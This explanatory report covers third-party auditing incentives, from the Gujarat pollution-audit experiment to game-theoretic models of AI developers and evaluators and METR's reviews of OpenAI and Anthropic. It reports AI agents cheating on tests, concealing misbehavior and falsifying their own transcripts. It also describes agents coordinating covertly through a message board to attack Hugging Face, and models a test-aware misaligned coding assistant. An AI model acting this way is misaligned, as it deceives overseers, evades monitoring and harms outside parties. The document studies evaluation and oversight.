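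Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
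- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings would be re-checked.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

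Late in the second year, the same colleges also made unannounced re-checks at plants audited under the old rules, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Under the old rules, auditors' reports on airborne particles clustered just below the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in re-checks. They reported 7% of plants above the limit, while re-checks found 59%. If the cluster had come from plants aiming to stay just within the law, the re-checks would have shown it too. Some re-checks also found much less pollution than the auditor had reported, probably because it was cheaper to write down a reading just under the limit than to take a measurement.

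The new rules made reports much more accurate, though not completely so:

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that re-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The last row means that under the old rules, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the limits when only about 56% were. The new rules removed about four fifths of this false compliance.

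In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules, which differed in who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone would check their work. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The result therefore cannot be explained by better auditors joining the new scheme.

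### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. That is a large reduction because pollution varied widely between plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, and the legal limit was 30.

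Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where a reading was over ten times the limit. Plants far above the limit therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit.

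The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because the estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. There is weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, but this comparison was not randomized and something else might have changed at the same time. At plants under the old rules, auditors also reported more accurately if their readings there had recently been re-checked,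 apparently because they realized it could happen again.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with some re-checks. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would still have reason to invent readings. These arguments are plausible, so a government that adopted only one part, such as random assignment, could not count on getting the same results as Gujarat.

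The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. The new rules also did little to get more plants to submit audits. Each year, about 30% of the plants subject to the rules submitted none, some because they disputed that the requirement applied to them and some because they preferred to risk a penalty.

### Credit ratings

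Bond issuers often choose and pay the agencies that rate them, much as the Gujarat plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this affects ratings. One of them, Strobl and Xia (2011), compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

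Comparing ratings of the same company avoids the main difficulty in such research, that companies with higher ratings may simply be safer. But it doesn't show which agency was more accurate, and nobody assigned the business at random. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single agency that rated collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, so the agency had better judgments available than the ones it sold. The size of the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades.

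The two studies suggest that a rater's commercial interest can distort its ratings even when it has the skill to rate accurately. Neither comparison isolates the effect of competition between agencies, which in the theory of paid certifiers can either improve reports or inflate them.

In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. This stops an issuer from refusing to pay for an unfavorable rating, but the agency may still hope for the issuer's next contract. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

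### From factories to AI models

The Gujarat reform relied on an agreed way to measure pollution. The re-checkers sampled the same pollutants at the same place with the same methods as the auditors, so a large and consistent gap between their readings suggested a false report. An AI evaluator could similarly rerun a fixed test on the same version of a model. But no standard procedure establishes whether a model would deceive its developer or help someone build a weapon, so two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions. Paying evaluators for agreement with a re-checker might then teach them to predict the re-checker's opinion.

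Pollution also has a legal limit, whereas many AI risks do not. The regulator used the limit to decide when to act, and the false reports were conspicuous because so many fell just below it. Even if an AI developer set its own numerical limit, it releases too few models for anyone to notice such a pattern. Without a limit, an evaluator can also mislead readers through emphasis and wording, which are harder to check than a false number.

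The plants cut their emissions because the regulator could shut them down. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits. Accurate reports on AI models would probably have less effect if nobody had the power or the will to act on them. Customers may not put pressure on developers either. Diners avoid dirty restaurants because they might get sick themselves, but much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never bought it.

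The number of evaluators matters for proposals to assign them to AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and a new auditor could learn what it needed in a day's visit. Only a few organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI systems, and each needs time to understand a developer's models and safeguards. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors have a lot to learn about a client, though longer assignments also give auditor and client more time to become friendly.

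Some facts about an AI evaluation are as easy to check as a pollution reading. Someone re-checking the evaluation could establish whether the evaluator ran the tests it listed, which version of the model it tested, and whether the report includes all the results. In Gujarat, where some auditors apparently reported readings they had never taken, even basic checks like these would have caught a good deal of misreporting.

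## Formal models of AI developers and evaluators

How much an evaluator can learn from a developer depends on how their interests conflict, though they also share several. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, including the developer. Fixing a flaw is usually cheaper before release than after. Both lose if the public stops trusting AI companies and the people who test their models.

The developer cares much more than the evaluator about release dates, trade secrets, legal liability and the share price. The evaluator needs access to the next model, wants to be taken seriously, and has a mission that may lead it to look harder for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety.

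These interests are partly shared. But a shared fear of disaster does not remove the conflict, because a developer bears only part of the harm it risks. Gan (2026) calls this the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's illustrative model, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months. A common rule on how much they devote to research would lengthen that period to 69 months, while restraint by one company alone achieves much less. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

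Suppose that launching a month early earns a developer 5 and adds a probability p of a disaster. The disaster would do 1,000 of harm, of which 100 would fall on the developer. The developer prefers to wait only if 100p is more than 5, which means p is above 5%. An evaluator that counts the earnings and all of the harm prefers to wait if p is above 0.5%. They agree when p is below 0.5% or above 5%, and disagree in between. If the developer is sure that the risk is below 5%, it wants approval whatever its tests show.

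### Four kinds of information

The conflict between developers and evaluators also depends on the kind of information being shared. The table applies the general models to four kinds. Its entries are inferences from those models, not findings of any study.

| Information | How opposed the interests are | Whether an evaluator can check it | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | Moderately: both want extreme dangers known, but bad results can delay a release | Partly: tests prove danger better than safety | Developers report the worst dangers and play down middling ones |
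| Incident records | Moderately: both learn from failures, but incidents bring liability | Each record, yes; whether the set is complete, rarely | Developers hide incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover |
| Training details that are trade secrets | Strongly over publication, weakly over confidential use | Yes, with access to internal records | Almost nothing in public, more in confidence if the evaluator doesn't leak |
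| Weaknesses in safeguards | Weakly over repair, strongly over publication | Yes, by attacking the safeguards | Frankness in private; in public, only good news |

Developers and others can both benefit from the disclosure of dangerous capabilities. For example, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a company may want to tell others that its new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse so that they can prepare. When the danger is less extreme, developers have reasons to slant their reports in either direction. *Expert Survey* (2025) notes that they can gain by understating a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they publish capability results to attract customers, but reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. Only 4 of the 13 companies it covers evaluated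 risks before release and reported the results at release. This is consistent with developers withholding results about risks, although some of the other nine may have had no results to withhold.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that sharing incidents and near-misses would help developers avoid repeating each other's mistakes. However, near-misses are easy to conceal because outsiders can't tell whether a developer that reports none had none or concealed them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes anonymizing and pooling the records, which would make disclosure less risky for developers but also make it harder to notice that a particular company never reports anything.

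*Trade secrets.* *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that companies may withhold information from a government institute that shares it too widely, especially if the institute cannot compel disclosure or doesn't know what to ask for. The safety framework of the developer xAI, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to redact publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property, but says it may give unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies. Since an evaluator has little use for a trade secret except to judge safety, keeping the secret confidential removes most of the conflict. But a developer can also call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, and the public cannot check whether it is one.

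Truthful disclosure can do harm when it reveals weaknesses in safeguards. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly to an attacker. The system always reveals when the defender is strong, because the attacker then stays away. The attacker can therefore infer from the system's silence that the defender is weak.

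Suppose half of all developers have weak safeguards. If attackers can't tell which ones, they make only minor attacks, and each developer loses 1. If developers with strong safeguards prove it, attackers leave them alone and launch major attacks on the rest, who lose 10 each. The average loss rises from 1 to 5, so unraveling helps the attacker here rather than the evaluator, as it did in earlier examples. Developers could lose less on average if they all committed in advance not to publish details of their safeguards, as long as evaluators could still see those details.

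### Private tests

A developer also decides what to train its model for, and a published test shows the developer what will count. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for NeurIPS 2026, models an evaluator that wants AI to do well on every task society cares about, weighted by importance. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others. The evaluator first announces a scoring rule and a method of choosing tasks. The developer, which cares only about the published score, then trains its model. Finally, the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

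If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator is unaware of some tasks. They propose that the evaluator instead draw one task at random from a private set. The developer then prepares for every task it thinks the set might contain, including ones the evaluator has never thought of.

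For example, suppose four skills matter equally, and a developer's resources let it reach any skill levels whose squares add up to 1. The evaluator can test only two of the skills.

| What the developer expects | Levels it trains for | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| A published test of two skills | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0.35 |
| A private test, 40% likely to be on each of those two and 10% on each of the others | 0.69, 0.69, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.43 |
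| A private test, equally likely to be on any of the four | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |

In general, society's loss is at most 4B × TV, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task, and TV measures how far the developer's expectations are from the tasks' true importance. The bound is loose. In the middle row, B is 1 and TV is 0.3, so the bound is 1.2, but the actual loss is 0.07.

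The gain depends on the developer overestimating the evaluator, and repeated tests correct that mistake. A score based on one task is also erratic. Using k tasks cuts the variance to about 1/k, but the developer has then seen kt tasks after t rounds. If |F| is the number of tasks that exist, and the developer's expectations were right at the start, the bound becomes

loss ≤ 4B × kt/(kt + |F|)

With 400 tasks in total, a test that uses 4 per round takes 100 rounds to reach half the maximum, and one that uses 32 takes about 13.

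An evaluator can counter this by finding gaps in its coverage, for instance from incident reports, and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated the game with skills estimated from 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When the evaluator filled gaps this way, the loss rose for a while and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default. The developers were simulated, so the results don't show how a real company would respond. Adding tasks is also slow in practice. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

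The model also assumes that developers want high scores, but on tests of dangerous capabilities they often want low ones. Private tests would then encourage a developer to suppress dangerous answers everywhere, not only on published questions. Broader suppression is useful, but the scores would not show whether the ability was gone or merely hidden.

In a follow-up, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, media and 51 groups of customers. Language models played the developers' strategy teams, the regulator and the funders. Moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three, including clinical reasoning. The private version of that test gave more credit for general reasoning, in which developers were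 already strong, so scores rose although the models were no better for those customers.

Secrecy itself doesn't seem to have caused this, because no stable pattern appeared when the private tests measured exactly what the public ones did. The result is a warning that outsiders cannot easily see when a private test no longer matches its description. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

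Truong and colleagues assume that the evaluator acts in society's interest. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds the possibility that companies influence a test's design, and finds that they gain more from doing so when the scores have higher stakes. A private test that decided whether a model could be released would therefore need strong protection from developers' influence.

### Warnings between rivals

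Developers also need to believe one another. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at ICML 2026, describes two competing companies, each with a private system for detecting signs of catastrophic risk. Each company decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Here the receiver has reason to suspect the sender of exaggerating the danger, because a rival that stops to work on safety falls behind.

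In the model, both companies fear losing their position, so they require too high a level of risk before acting, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. A company can also undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

An example with invented numbers shows why verification matters. Suppose one risk in five is serious. A company warns its rival about every serious risk. It also warns about a quarter of the other risks, showing only its most alarming results to make them look serious. A warning then has a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50% chance of being justified. If the rival acts only when that chance is above 60%, it ignores every warning, including the true ones. If it could expose three quarters of the misleading warnings, the remaining warnings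 would be justified 80% of the time, and it would act on them. An external evaluator trusted by both companies could do this checking without revealing either company's secrets to the other.

However, better monitoring does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each stop developing a dangerous technology. If neither has much trust in the other's rationality, they race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster detection of a rival's decision to stop can then make early stopping unstable at first, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Early stopping becomes stable again only once detection is fast enough.

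*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay before a company's internal progress becomes visible to others. During that delay, a company could break a promise to slow down without its rivals noticing, and an evaluator that sees only released models would be too late to catch it. In Gan's model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if all of them publish their capability findings at once. Publication goes well beyond monitoring because it removes the chance to get ahead, and it would require companies to give up their most closely guarded trade secrets.

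### Paying auditors to be vigilant

In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) ask how a government should pay auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones. In their model, an auditor first chooses whether to invest in high-quality methods. AI companies see this choice and decide whether to develop their systems safely. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but earns 1 unit less than a low-quality auditor, which never catches one. In the cases of most interest, companies behave safely only if their auditor is high-quality.

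The government could pay a bounty for each unsafe company caught, or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from those that miss unsafe behavior. Bova et al. call the latter "vigilant incentives". With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn the following:

| Auditor | Companies' response | Earnings with a bounty | Earnings with vigilant incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | Safe | −1 | 0.2 |
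| Low quality | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |

A good auditor never collects the bounty, because its presence deters the behavior it would be paid to catch, and a larger bounty doesn't change this. Vigilant incentives work as long as the payment exceeds 1, the extra cost of quality. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) classifies the model as an inspection game, and inspection games have the same problem.

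Bova et al. also simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers. Bounties had almost no effect. With vigilant incentives, many auditors chose high quality, though some lapsed after things had gone well for a while. The benefits were weaker with ten AI companies, which is closer to the number of companies at the frontier.

The model assumes that the government eventually learns of everything a bad auditor missed. If it learns of only a share d, a low-quality auditor keeps its payment the rest of the time, and the payment has to exceed 1/d. That means more than 2 if the government learns of half of all failures, and more than 10 if it learns of a tenth. Vigilant incentives are therefore better suited to frequent, visible failures than to rare disasters. They also give an auditor that discovers its own mistake a reason to keep quiet about it.

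*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models the error and delay in detecting danger through tests. It suggests that money spent on tests that reduce neither may indicate bad incentives.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models news media instead of auditors. Users can pay for reports that are correct with probability q. If all users follow these reports, a company gains from being safe when (2q − 1) times its benefit from being adopted exceeds the cost of safety. If reports are right 90% of the time, safety is worthwhile for the company when it costs less than 80% of that benefit. If they are right 60% of the time, the limit falls to 20%. But once nearly all products are safe, users do better by not paying for reports, and companies can become careless again. The same could happen if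 the public stopped reading evaluations of AI developers.

### Examining a safety argument

Developers increasingly defend a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that game theory can expose the assumptions in such arguments. The players are an evaluator and an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend.

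In their example, a coding assistant passes 1,000 tests without producing insecure code. Before the tests, there was an even chance that it was misaligned. What the result proves depends on how a misaligned system would behave:

| Assumption about a misaligned system | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| It writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the setting | 0.004% | Below 1 in 20,000 |
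| It can't tell tests from real use, and picks the rate that serves it best | 37% | 27% |
| It recognizes every test | 100% | 50% |

In the middle case, the system does best by inserting a vulnerability about one time in 1,000, which would put about ten vulnerabilities into 10,000 real uses. If it recognizes every test, even a million tests would not show whether it inserts vulnerabilities in real use.

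The same method applies when a company presents the argument. A safety case that cites 1,000 passed tests also depends on the company not having run several sets of tests and reported only the best, and on its having tested the version it is releasing. An evaluator could ask the company to write down each such assumption, work out how much the company would gain by violating it, and spend its limited time on the assumptions where that gain is largest.

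### Who the developer is

All of these models treat a developer as a single player, but a company contains people who want different things. Bova et al. point out that advocates of AI safety often work inside AI companies, and warn that setting auditors against companies could make agreement with them harder. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling it absurd to race at all costs given the stakes, a view the company's sales staff may not share.

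The evaluator's expected loss therefore depends on who sends the message. Suppose the safety team has a bias of 0.05 and the communications staff a bias of 0.20. In the standard cheap-talk model, the evaluator's expected loss is 0.016 if it hears from the safety team and 0.061 if it hears from the communications staff. An evaluator may thus learn more from talking directly with researchers than from a better-written official report. Treating the developer as a single player is reasonable for official statements if one office has to approve them all. It is less reasonable for predicting how long a company can keep a secret that many employees know and some object to.

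### Invented payoffs

Nobody has measured the payoffs in these models. Bova and colleagues set the extra cost of a good auditor at 1 for convenience. Truong and colleagues concede that their results depend on developers' beliefs, which can't always be measured. Kovařík and colleagues warn against mistaking a result about a model for a result about reality. They give their own middle case as an example, since it seems to imply that enough tests can make the harm arbitrarily small. This is false if the system can do harm that the evaluator fails to recognize.

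Some conclusions hold up better than others when a model's assumptions are wrong. In Bova's model, bounties fail whatever the price. Gan's figures of 18 and 69 months depend on the calibration, so policymakers should not plan around them. Dave and colleagues label each assumption as calibrated, anchored in evidence or stipulated, which makes it easier to see which results to doubt.

In the early launch example, the developer bore a tenth of the harm from a disaster, and the two sides disagreed when the added risk was between 0.5% and 5%. If the developer bore half the harm, they would disagree only between 0.5% and 1%. They still disagree over some range of risks as long as the developer bears less than all of the harm, so the guess about its share affects how often they will disagree but not whether they can.

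## What AI developers have shown external evaluators

METR's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are among the best documented between developers and an external evaluator. METR lists 15 evaluations of AI models between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers cooperated in 12 of them. In the other three, METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement.

### From tests to written assurances

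In April 2025 METR published an evaluation of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. In such tests, METR gives a model tasks to complete on its own and records how well it does. The developer cannot forge the results, because METR sees them directly. But the developer supplies the version tested, and METR learns little from the results about how the developer trained the model, what went wrong during internal use, or whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

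For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR added an assurance checklist, in which it asks the developer to confirm assumptions that its conclusions depend on. One such assumption might be that training did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. If training did teach this, the evaluator can learn little from reasoning that looks innocent.

An assurance is weaker evidence than proof but stronger than cheap talk, because it is specific and leaves a record that could later embarrass the developer. METR probably can't check most of the answers itself. If a conclusion depends on five assurances, each with an independent 95% chance of being accurate, the chance that all five are accurate is only 77%. The public can check even less. The published GPT-5 evaluation left out material including some details and wording of the checklist. METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions and said that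 none of them affected METR's conclusions.

### Reading the developer's own risk reports

Two months later, Anthropic let METR examine its whole argument that the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's wishes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared: the unredacted report containing this argument, an internal team's draft critique of it, sample data from Anthropic's tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed an internal danger threshold. Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist, and METR followed up in writing and in calls. For example, METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

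METR could compare the unredacted report with the public one. The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. They covered technical matters such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. METR judged the redactions reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarize some withheld information that mattered to METR's conclusions, about how Anthropic's models differed in capability. Anthropic then added some details to the public version.

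Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the redactions hide harmless information or damaging information, much as investors in Dye's model can't tell why a manager is silent. An evaluator that has seen the redacted material can tell, but the public then has to trust the evaluator.

The review also seems to have improved Anthropic's report. An earlier version of the review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier ones. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion.

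METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a wider pilot that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined in early 2026. In May, METR reviewed part of another Anthropic report less favorably. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this. Part of that evidence was an internal survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

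METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field.

The miscount may well have been an honest mistake, but readers who see only the totals cannot find errors like this. METR had access to non-public material, presumably including the individual answers. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it published its original review alongside an updated one. Without the original review, readers of the corrected report would not have known how weak the first version was.

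### Incidents that OpenAI chose to share

For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works), updated answers to a questionnaire, and information about incidents inside the company. METR's own tests were hard to interpret because the model cheated so often. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR therefore relied partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied to judge whether the model was far ahead of others.

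In some of the incidents, the model concealed its misbehavior. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on how complete the set of incidents was.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team noticed in late May, about a month before METR published its evaluation, that an agent was using an improvised message board. It is unclear whether METR knew. OpenAI may not have considered this relevant to GPT-5.6 Sol, since the board arose while other, experimental models were being trained. The company also says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know the board existed. A developer's answers can therefore be incomplete even if everyone who writes them is honest.

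### The Hugging Face investigation

In July, OpenAI's agents rebuilt the message board and used it to organize a serious attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. It intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through a system for installing software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report as outsiders pressed for details.

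On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried it out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records the investigators saw date from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behavior.

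The agreement excluded the agents' use of message boards during training since May and their breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also excluded how training had produced the behavior, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how the company had handled the incident. The investigators could therefore learn much more about the agents than about OpenAI.

OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but the investigators spent six days there over three visits. Their main evidence was transcripts, each recording what one agent did and thought.

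| Visit | Records from OpenAI | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full message board only late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | The same records, with more time and computing power | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier ones | The records covered just over 90% of activity on the message board |

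After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe in their report what was missing. OpenAI accepted, explaining that the full data would take much longer to assemble.

The investigators then measured the gap by picking messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found which agents had written only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set. On the third visit, the investigators took a new random sample of 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and identified the likely author of six more.

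Milgrom's argument for full disclosure requires that the records can be verified as complete. The investigators could come close to this because the message board gave them a separate record of what the agents had done, so they could tell when transcripts were missing. OpenAI may have supplied the missing transcripts because a published report saying that the investigators had seen less than a third of the activity would have aroused suspicion. Or it may have just needed time to provide them, as it said.

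The investigators learned from the fuller records, only on the third visit, that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case seemed to be a small test.

### Payment, redactions and criticism

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free computing worth about $400,000. The investigators needed it to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyze the transcripts, which were far too long to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and the investigators acknowledge that the model could have misled them. They could not run the experimental model behind the other roughly 95%, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

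The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It removed details of how it had trained and used the experimental model. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out in the public report. They also edited that report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

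The investigators also disclose in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outside researchers after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgments in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their conclusions. The pressure resembles the earlier example of an unpaid evaluator that softens its reports to keep its access, except that the investigators were concerned about developers in general. The disclosure is valuable, but readers cannot correct for the effect because they don't know which passages it changed or by how much.

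OpenAI published its own account on the same day, describing the METR and Redwood investigation as independent. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Some of what OpenAI disclosed reflects badly on it, including the warning sign in late May. It also wrote that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning was not running on these evaluations, and that the current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The outside investigation's narrow scope therefore did not keep these facts secret, but the public has only OpenAI's word for them.

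Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also left out the exact prompt the company had given the agents. The outside investigators described the instructions only in general terms.

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* thought the investigation's team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. A third argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the investigators again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for access, even if nobody says so.

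The objection to the scope seems the strongest, because full editorial freedom would not have helped the investigators answer questions they had agreed not to investigate.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes earlier friction over that investigation. A vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

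The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. In September a news site had reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, used a technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to the news site, and all three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company.

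The three describe different reasons for their dismissal. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company long ago to remove her access to the inbox, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

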